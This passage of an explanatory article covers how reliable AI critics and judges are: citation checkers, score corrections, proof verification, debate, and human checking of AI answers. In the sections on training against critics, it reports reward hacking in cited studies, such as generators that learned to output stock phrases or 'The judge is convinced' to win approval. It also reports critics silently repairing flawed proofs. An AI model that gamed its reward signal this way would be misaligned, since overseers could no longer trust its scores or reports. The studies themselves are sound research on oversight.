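Here are two invented cases with 10,000 outputs each. The hit rates are the ones Zhou and colleagues measured for one critic on outputs from a weak generator and a strong one.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw rate | 30% | 5% |
| Hit rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flawed outputs flagged | 2,040 of 3,000 | 85 of 500 |
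| Correct outputs flagged | 700 of 7,000 | 190 of 9,500 |
| Accepted outputs that are flawed | 13% | 4.3% |
| Flags that are right | 74% | 31% |

Accepted work from the strong generator is still much better, but mostly because its work had fewer flaws before review. The critic cuts the weak generator's flaw rate from 30% to 13%, but the strong generator's only from 5% to 4.3%.

Many of the strong generator's flaws get through because the critic's hit rate is low. Raising it would not make most flags right, because flaws are so rare. If the critic kept the hit rate of 0.68 and false-alarm rate of 0.10 it had with the weak generator, only 1.8% of the strong generator's accepted outputs would be flawed, but just 26% of the critic's flags would be right. A flag is stronger evidence of a flaw with the strong generator, since it multiplies the odds that an output is flawed by H/F, which is 8.5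 for the strong generator and 6.8 for the weak one, but those odds start much lower.

Lowering the critic's threshold helps only a little. With the strong generator, the equal-variance formula predicts that allowing a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would raise the hit rate to about 0.43 and cut the share of flawed accepted outputs to 3.2%. The critic would catch another 129 flaws but raise another 760 false alarms, so only about one in seven of the extra flags would be right. In the earlier code review example, catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm takes another five, so a flag is worth raising if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. By that measure, the critic's original flags are worth raising on average, but the extra ones are not.

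### When a citation checker pays for itself

Conferences already face this problem with references made up by language models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on references with 14 kinds of error, from identifiers that lead nowhere to real papers with the wrong authors. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad, which matches the 2% flaw rate that the paper treats as realistic for a conference. None of the models in the table is among the best of late 2026.

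| Checker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bad references caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 18 | 151 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 17 | 403 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 18 | 688 | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Opus 4.7 catch the same share of bad references, but someone using DeepSeek-V3.2 would have to check more than two-thirds of the reference list by hand. For a conference with 5,000 papers of 50 references each, even Opus 4.7 would raise about 38,000 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take more than 1,200 hours.

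Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share of correct flags because it flags less readily, not because it is better at recognizing bad references. Its d' is about 1.6, compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.7 used a threshold strict enough to flag only 5% of good references, it would catch about 75% of the bad ones, and about 24% of its flags would be correct.

Even a flaw rate of 2% may be an overestimate for published papers. An audit by the company GPTZero found made-up citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Unless the audit missed many, only about 1% of all references would be fake even if every reference in those 53 papers were. HALLMARK also counts real papers cited with wrong details, which such an audit may leave out. At a flaw rate of 0.5%, only 2.9% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right.

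Whether a checker is worth using therefore depends on the flaw rate, how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and how much time people have to check flags. Kim and colleagues recommend a checker with few false alarms for a conference with limited reviewing time, and one with a high hit rate when bad references are common or a fake reference in print would be very damaging. In the table, switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Opus 4.7 catches about nine more bad references but adds about 102 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

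False alarms are less of a problem for an author checking a single paper than for a conference. On a paper with 50 references, Opus 4.7 would raise about eight, which the author could probably check and dismiss in 15 minutes.

The best results came from running two checkers in sequence. A rule-based program looks up each reference in databases, and a language model investigates only those the program can't settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the pair caught 99% of bad references and flagged 3.7% of good ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of the pair's flags would be right. But Kim and colleagues treat the pair's performance as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

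Most of the remaining misses were nearly correct references. Almost every model did worst on titles that differ from a real paper's by a word or two and on real papers listed with another paper's authors.

### Correcting a generator's score for the critic's mistakes

Developers also use critics to estimate how often a generator is right, since having people grade thousands of outputs is expensive. The share of outputs that the critic accepts is a biased estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects this bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

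If a share θ of the outputs is correct, the critic accepts a share:

p = θ(1 − F) + (1 − θ)(1 − H)

Solving for θ gives the corrected estimate:

θ = (p − (1 − H)) / (H − F)

People grade a small calibration set to estimate H and F, and the critic judges everything else. Lee and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the critic, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

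The correction doesn't require the calibration set to have the same flaw rate as the outputs being scored, which is an advantage over several rival methods. But it does require H and F to be the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that developers who reuse one calibration for several generators are assuming that the critic judges them all alike.

Suppose a developer calibrates a critic on a weak generator and finds that it accepts 95% of correct outputs and rejects 68% of flawed ones. The developer then uses it to score a strong generator that is right 80% of the time. The critic still accepts 95% of correct outputs but now rejects only 17% of flawed ones. It therefore accepts 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 92.6% of all outputs, and the corrected estimate is:

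(0.926 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.05) = 0.96

The generator is 80% correct, but its raw score is about 93% and its corrected score is 96%, so the correction makes the estimate worse. The correction assumes that the critic accepts about a third of flawed outputs, so it counts nearly all accepted outputs as correct. A perfect generator would score 100%, so if the critic is equally lenient to all strong generators, every generator between 80% and 100% correct gets a corrected score between 96% and 100%. The correction also exaggerates the improvement from weak to strong generators. A weak generator that is 70% correct would get a corrected score of 70%, so the true gap of 10 percentage points between it and the 80% generator would appear as 26.

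A spot check would reveal the problem, but the confidence interval would not, since it covers only sampling error. According to the calibration, about 1.3% of the accepted outputs should be flawed, so an expert who reads 50 of them should find one flawed output at most. The true share is 18%, so the expert would find about nine.

Recalibrating on the strong generator's outputs removes the bias but leaves a very noisy estimate, because H − F has fallen from 0.63 to 0.12 and the formula divides by it. With 100 correct and 100 flawed outputs in the calibration set, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points, compared with 3 if the critic still caught 68% of flaws. Having people grade 200 of the strong generator's outputs without a critic would also give a standard error of about 3 points.

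Lee and colleagues calculate that a critic that is equally accurate on correct and flawed outputs, and whose verdicts cost almost nothing, must judge at least 85% of each correctly to beat spending the same human effort on direct grading. The required accuracy rises as the generator improves, and by their formula it is about 96% when 95% of the generator's outputs are correct. None of the seven critics they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

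A critic's calibration can also go out of date even if the generator stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Opus 4.7 in May and September 2026 with the same prompt and settings. Its hit rate rose from 75% to 91% and its false-alarm rate from 7% to 15%. Its d' rose only from about 2.1 to 2.3, so the model served under that name had mostly become more likely to flag outputs, whether or not they contained errors. The false-alarm rate also depends on the material. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of good references to papers from 2021 to 2023 but 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which came out after its training data ended.

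### When the generator learns to satisfy the critic

People often use a critic's verdicts to choose which outputs to keep, which changes the mix of errors in those outputs. For example, a critic might catch 89% of visible errors but only 10% of blind-spot errors, which the generator can't tell from correct work. If blind-spot errors make up 30% of all errors before checking, they make up more than three-quarters of the errors in the accepted outputs. Running the same critic again would then catch few of the remaining errors, even if its new verdicts were independent of the first ones.

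Training on a critic's judgments also changes what the generator produces. In a common method, the generator writes several answers to each question, and the critic accepts or rejects each one. Training then makes answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. If the critic accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the generator gets the same reward for it as for a right one.

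*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies of such training, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a critic errs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. They multiply the learning signal by H − F, so it still points the right way as long as H is greater than F. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which left H − F at 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

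Errors that the generator can trigger at will are much more dangerous. In another study in the review, the critic tended to accept any answer that opened with a stock phrase, and by the end of training 94% of the generator's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". The review also points out that nearly all published error rates for critics come from fixed sets of outputs, so they may understate how often a critic errs once a generator is learning from it. (What the review calls a false positive is a miss in the terms used here.)

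Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran a controlled experiment with a critic that overlooks near misses. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The critic was a program that had the right answer but accepted any answer within a set percentage of it. Its psychometric function was therefore a perfect step, with a hit rate of zero for errors within that percentage and 100% for larger ones.

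By about the 50th of 500 training steps, the program was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Its cutoff for accepting answers had not changed, but the models had learned to get close enough to pass. Since almost every answer now earned the same reward, the models had little left to learn from. Their true accuracy did not collapse, but it stopped rising well below the level models reached with an accurate critic. Nobody could have predicted from the program's hit rate before training that it would fall almost to zero.

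In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI critics wrongly gave credit to answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. For each question, a critic had a list of criteria and credited each one it judged that the answer met. One set of runs used a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the critic had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

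| Critic used in training | Subject | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise under GPT-4o-mini could have happened without the generator getting better at fooling the critic. Once a generator stops improving, few of its new credits are deserved, so the critic's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. Flags become less reliable when flaws are rare for the same reason. But the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept climbing, while those from the three reference models rose much less. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still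 improving at the end.

Many of the answers that the critic wrongly credited were nearly correct, and 36% met only part of a criterion, for example by giving one of two required facts. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the generator seems to have produced more of the errors that the critic already missed rather than new kinds.

Judges who compared whole answers without the list of criteria preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with the better critic, gpt-oss-120b. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, so it had learned to satisfy a list that left out some of what makes an answer good.

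### Do small errors matter?

In some work, the small errors that a critic misses do little harm. A reference that gives the right title and authors but the wrong conference will still lead a reader to the paper. Kim and colleagues found that treating such references as acceptable changes which checker performs best, because flags on them then count as false alarms. People who deploy a critic therefore have to decide which small errors to tolerate before they can judge how well it works.

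A proof, by contrast, can fail because of a single false step. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and each has a 99.9% chance of being sound, independently of the others. About 18% of such proofs contain a false step, and a critic that catches half of the false steps still leaves about 10% of proofs with one. Mathematicians can often repair a false step, and the theorem may be true anyway, but the proof doesn't establish it until someone makes the repair. A single error can be just as serious in software, as with the one-line change that would have broken a login system.

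Small errors that are harmless individually may matter when they add up. If 10,000 invoices are each off by one cent, the total will typically be off by about a dollar when the errors are randomly high or low, but by $100 when they are all too high. A critic that overlooks small errors in only one direction can leave this kind of one-sided error in the total.

Egashira and colleagues found a similar effect in training. They narrowed the range of near misses that their program accepted to only those above the right answer, or only those below it. The program then made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but the models ended up less accurate than with the full range, especially the larger model. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

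So the objection holds for work where errors stay small when combined and nobody is training a generator against the critic. It fails for proofs, for much of software, and for decisions that rest on many pieces of work that share a mistake.

### Can more spending fix oversight?

Safety research may be a case of that last kind. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe, and people combine the results into an overall estimate of the risk. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

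They argue that much of this research calls for judgments that people make unreliably, such as how much an experiment on a small model says about a large one. Agents trained to win reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. If agents also design the measures of safety that later research relies on, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that uses it. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but in this research a mistake might not come to light until someone releases a dangerous system.

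Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Reviewing each paper more carefully won't help if no reviewer questions the assumption.

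*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues that people could understand almost any single action an AI system takes, given enough time, but that AI systems will take so many actions that doing this for all of them would be too expensive. For example, a reviewer could read the whole record of how an agent wrote a pull request and work out whether the code is harmful, but couldn't do that for thousands of pull requests a day. On this view, the purpose of oversight methods is to get better judgments for the same cost.

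That cost can grow quickly as the generator improves. In the flaw-rate calculations above, the critic has to check about five outputs for each flaw it catches with the weak generator and about 118 with the strong one. A critic that caught 68% of the strong generator's flaws would need to check only 29, so it would be worth paying up to four times as much per output for it, even if catching more flaws had no other benefit. Shlegeris also suggests that large models may learn from fewer examples, in which case developers could afford to spend much more on judging each one.

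The two arguments conflict only if people disagree about which errors more effort would reveal. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to catch with any amount of effort, but thinks this is implausible for the first AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous, which may not be much smarter than people. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect that to change as the work gets harder to check.

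For code and mathematics, the evidence so far mostly favors Shlegeris's view. Stronger critics catch far more errors in the same work, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, a better critic stopped the share of wrong credits from rising. But at least 15% of new credits were still wrong, so it had blind spots too.

The evidence on research judgment is less clear. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about safety proposals much more often after they discussed their scores and the team dropped the close or uncertain cases. Some of that gain came from extra effort, which supports Shlegeris, and some came from leaving out the hardest cases to judge, the ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

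An experiment could test which of the two views is right. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Shlegeris proposes measuring how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it. Combining these proposals would show how the hit rate changes with the resources used per paper, at a fixed false-alarm rate. If the hit rate kept rising, the problem would be a lack of resources. If it levelled off with many errors still hidden, adding resources to the same kind of review would not find them.

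## Which methods help critics find subtle errors?

The best-supported methods are asking a critic several different questions about the same work and splitting a long proof into parts that it checks one at a time. Both improve discrimination, the critic's ability to tell correct work from flawed work. Longer reasoning raises the hit rate, but the published scores don't show how much of that gain comes from better discrimination. An independent critique can help a weaker judge if the judge checks its claims. Repeating one question and taking a majority vote helps very little.

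### Longer reasoning and majority votes

Pandit and colleagues tried longer reasoning and voting on Hard2Verify, their benchmark of olympiad solutions with expert grades for every step. GPT-5 and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for how much they reason before giving a verdict. Moving from low to high raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6 and gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. GPT-5 gained about nine points and reached 85.8.

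The score is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flawed steps flagged and the share of correct steps passed, so a change in the score doesn't show which share changed. At the high setting, gpt-oss-120B flagged 61.7% of flawed steps and 5.5% of correct ones, for a d' of 1.90. The two rates at the low setting are unpublished, but its score of 61.5 limits what they could be.

| Assumed false-alarm rate at the low setting | Implied hit rate | Implied d' |
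|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 1.92 |
| 5.5% | 46% | 1.49 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.20 |

In every row, more reasoning raised the hit rate by at least about 15 percentage points. Discrimination improved only if the false-alarm rate at the low setting was above about 2%. Lenient critics on this benchmark had false-alarm rates of 2% to 3%, so a lower threshold for flagging could explain much of the gain.

To test voting, Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B judge each solution 32 times at low reasoning effort. They drew sets of 4 to 16 judgments and took the majority verdict on each step. The score barely changed as the sets grew, and never came close to the score for one judgment at high reasoning effort. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential, so a critic gains more from thinking longer about each step than from several quick readings.

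Majority voting can also make a critic more likely to miss an error, because it reinforces what the critic usually does. If a critic detects a particular error in 30% of its readings, a majority of 15 independent readings will flag that error only 5% of the time. Flagging a step whenever at least one of the 15 readings detects an error would catch the same error 99.5% of the time. But if each reading had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a correct step, this method would flag that step 26% of the time.

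### Asking different questions about the same proof

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open-weight models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. On average, the smaller models' miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

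The researchers read the smaller models' explanations and found two common failures, which they illustrate with GPT-OSS-120B. In the first, the critic repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, it accepted a proof's invalid combination of inequalities without looking further. In the second, the critic invents a missing argument. When another proof left out some cases, the critic supplied its own justification instead of reporting the gap. This is clearer evidence of silent repair than Ma and colleagues had, because the critic's text contains the argument it added.

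Naik and colleagues then looked for prompts that would prevent these failures:

1. GPT-5 Mini located the error in each of 140 flawed proofs, with the help of a correct solution and a marking scheme. The researchers checked 15 of its annotations.
2. Claude Code wrote and revised prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Its goal was to have at least one prompt that exposed the error in each proof.
3. A further call to GPT-OSS-120B checked whether the critic's complaint matched the annotated error.

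The search produced 12 prompts that together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors. The strictest, which tells the critic to assume the proof is wrong, caught 108 on its own. Others give the critic a specific job, such as trying to refute every lemma with a small counterexample. Because the critic tends to repair proofs, one prompt asks it to fix the proof, then reject the original if the fix required any concrete change.

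The model caught 137 of 140 errors with at least one of the 12 prompts. This isn't the hit rate of a usable critic, because the search tuned the prompts on those same proofs and the count ignores false alarms. One prompt rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, the highest rate among the 12, so a critic that rejected a proof whenever any prompt objected would reject at least that share of correct proofs.

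A strict prompt from earlier research, which told critics to evaluate proofs step by step, caused the same problem. Most models missed almost no errors, but the critics rejected so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic checking step by step can overlook how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem in one step.

They therefore ran a second search, this time for the best balanced accuracy. The resulting method makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts. The specialized prompts check, for example, whether the proof meets the conditions of each theorem it uses, or whether it proves exactly what the problem requires. The method accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls approve it.

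With this vote, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones, which gives a d' of about 2.2 and a c of 0. These figures may be slightly too good because the test set included the 200 proofs used in the search. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning missed only 5% of flawed proofs. It rejected more correct proofs than GPT-OSS-120B with the vote, but its d' was still higher unless it rejected more than about 30% of them.

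The method improved discrimination, since it reduced both misses and false alarms. It also worked for models that the search had not used. On one of the three datasets, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs on which three runs all agreed rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

The improvement seems to come from the variety of questions. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the varied prompts, even with the most favorable voting threshold chosen afterwards. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt also did worse, performing about as well as an ordinary prompt. A checklist is apparently less useful when the critic has to attend to every item at once.

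### Splitting a proof into modules

A long proof can hide an error in the distance between two passages. A lemma on page 2 might establish one thing, and page 9 might use it as if it established something stronger. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, try to expose such errors by rewriting the proof before checking it:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model compares the rewrite with the original and corrects any differences.
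2. **Separate checking.** The model checks each module on its own, and assumes that the earlier results it relies on are true.
3. **Calibration.** Another call reads all the complaints and decides which are serious enough to count.
4. **Repetition.** The whole procedure runs several times, and a single flag in any run is enough to reject the proof.

One olympiad solution showed early on that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample, since it contains no number along with its negative but has numbers of both signs. The critic caught the error after a rewrite of the solution put the earlier result next to the lemma that used it.

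Barkallah and colleagues report recall (the hit rate on known errors) and precision (the share of flags that match a known error). They first tested their modular method on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, against the same model reading the original solution. After eight runs, both had caught about 90% of the flawed steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false flags. Discrimination therefore improved modestly. For example, if the ordinary critic wrongly flagged 20% of correct steps, cutting that to 14.4% would add about 0.2 to d'.

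The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to check 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Mathematicians had refereed these proofs for a project called First Proof and identified 24 distinct errors. In a single run, the modular method had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.77, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 for the ordinary critic. The modular method therefore found about three more errors and raised perhaps one more false flag. Repeated runs raised its recall to 0.71 but left the ordinary critic's almost unchanged, so flagging more did not close the gap. With only 24 errors, the size of the advantage is uncertain.

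The hardest test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later posted corrections, with 109 known errors in all. After eight runs, each approach still missed roughly 40% of the errors, although the modular method caught more than the other and had better precision. Both also raised several flags per paper that matched no known error.

Some of those unmatched flags point to real errors, because the list contains only errors that the authors noticed and described. The count of unmatched flags is therefore an upper bound on false alarms. This also makes methods harder to compare, since one with fewer unmatched flags could have raised fewer false alarms or found fewer unlisted errors. The recall figures may be too high, because a flag counted as a hit if it named the right lemma, even if the reason given was wrong. The First Proof test avoided both problems by using referees' reports that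 explained each error.

Barkallah and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Translating the proof and checking it in one call still beat the ordinary critic, so translation helps by itself. Without the calibrator's judgment, the method did worse than the ordinary critic because it accepted every complaint about every module. Checking the original steps one at a time, without translation, made the critic more cautious. It then needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of one pass by the ordinary critic.

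One risk of translation is that the model might fix an error while rewriting the proof. The model is instructed not to do this, and the translation is compared with the original to catch any such fixes. Dropping that comparison cut the cost by about a quarter and made the results only slightly worse.

### What a formal proof checker can't tell

A fully formal proof removes the need for a language model to judge the argument. A person or a model writes the proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If that program works correctly, it accepts every valid step and rejects every invalid one, however small the error or persuasive the writing.

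Most mathematics isn't written in a formal language. Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries still lack much of what modern research uses, and that formalizing a research result can take months or years of expert work, even with AI. Their method works on proofs as mathematicians write them, but without the guarantee that formal verification provides.

A failed attempt to formalize a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong, because the translator may have been unable to formalize a correct proof. Formalization can also succeed when the original proof has a gap. If the translator fills the gap, the formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but the original proof is still incomplete.

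The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement matches the intended one. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Someone who formalizes "n − 1 is less than n" with natural numbers therefore gets a statement that is false when n is 0. The checker would correctly accept a disproof of that statement, but the disproof would not apply to the intended statement about ordinary integers.

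Epoch AI, a research organization that runs mathematics benchmarks, faces this problem with a set of 68 formalized conjectures. It took 50 from an existing Google project and had AI formalize the other 18. It says a solution that passes Lean's checks is trustworthy if the problem statement is formalized correctly, but warns that its own statements may contain errors. A reviewer still has to look for subtle errors, but in the statement and its definitions rather than in the proof, which is usually much longer.

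### A weak critic that only suggests a direction

A critic may be useful even if it can't judge the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments, and the strong model revises. The comment can be as general as "check the boundary case".

On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B got 71.7% right alone and 75.0%, or two more problems, after comments from Qwen3-1.7B, which got only 40% right itself. Pairing Phi-4 with its smaller version raised scores by 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 10.5 points on a test of following precise instructions.

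The researchers also reused comments across different answers to the same question. They called a comment "good" if it had led the strong model to correct a wrong answer, and "misleading" if it had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows how often at least one of 16 final answers was right.

| Comment given to Phi-4 | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
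| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Written for that answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Good, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Random, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Misleading, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the quality of the comment mattered a good deal. On the instruction test, scores rose 10 points even when the comments were misleading, so much of the benefit probably came from a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test revision without comments, which would have settled this.

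They then trained the strong model to give, without comments, the answers it would have given with them. Its average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on the instruction test. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Before each round, the researchers kept only comments that had led to a correct revision, so the method still needed a reliable way to check answers.

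None of this shows whether the weak model can reliably tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, because it never labels an output as either and so has no hit rate or false-alarm rate. A stronger model can use its comments to improve its work, but the comments can't establish that the result is correct.

### One critique for a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. The strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Both could then reply before the weaker model decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution and there was no critic.

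The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In these three, the judges' macro-F1, a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, rose by 14 to 16 percentage points, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same, so they became better at telling the two apart.

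In one success, the critic caught an error in a program for building a tree with a given sum of subtree sizes. For a tree with n nodes, the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the program only rejected sums below n. Without the critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and showed that with three nodes, the program would accept a sum of 3, although the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

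The other two pairings showed no benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also checked less for themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues' summary of their own experiments, describes a program that gave the right answer for every n from 1 upward but the wrong one for n = 0. The critic pointed out the error. The judge then wrote out a table of checks that included a special case for n = 0, which the code did not contain, and confidently dismissed the objection. It had evaluated a corrected version of the program, much as GPT-OSS-120B repaired proofs.

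Telling the judge to be more skeptical did not help either. An early prompt that did so made one judge reject many more correct solutions without catching correspondingly more wrong ones.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, removing the replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. One independent critique can therefore improve the verdict with less computation than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend first measuring whether the critic beats the judge on a sample of labelled work, then reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

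Replies may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on a judge's verdicts and weakened the judge in some runs. With no opponent, the model learned tricks such as writing "The judge is convinced". When the model had an opponent and could reply to it, training under the weakened judge made it nearly as accurate as a model trained under the normal judge with an opponent but no reply. The weakened judge was still less accurate than the normal one, so the reply made up for only part of its weakness.

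### People who check AI answers

When McAleese and colleagues paired people with CriticGPT, the people helped mainly by removing bugs that CriticGPT had invented. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder situation, in which people with less expertise in the subject than the AI checked its answers after being told that the AI was usually right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

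Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not reliable. People who had read the arguments moved less toward the model's answer in general, which seems to explain why they did better on questions that the model got wrong. The experiment found no evidence that they had become better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

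Some participants found errors by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation.

In the second experiment, people used the internet to research the claims in GPT-4's answers, and half of them also got research advice from GPT-4. The advice didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks up a mostly accurate answer will confirm many of its details, which can make the one false claim seem more credible too.

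These models are old, and the methods were simple. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), says the results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. It recommends comparing any oversight method with simply accepting the model's answer, a baseline that gets harder to beat as models improve.

### AI reviews of benchmark answers

Benchmarks provide a practical case, because a wrong problem or answer key can survive expert review and then distort every score. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks in Leipzig*). A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected set. It had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors.

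These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, but they do show that the first count missed some faulty problems. It flagged a third of the 350 problems, or about 117, and 147 needed changes. Even if every flag was right, the first count covered at most about 80% of the faulty problems. Some of the rest may have had lesser faults that it deliberately left out. The high flaw rate also made the review worthwhile. With 42% of problems flawed, if a critic caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones, about 84% of its flags would be correct.

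An AI review of Stump and colleagues' benchmark of 100 research-level questions flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. The authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed three. They later compared their answers with models' solutions and corrected four more answers with errors that the review had missed. GPT-5.5 Pro had already given the corrected answer for three of those four.

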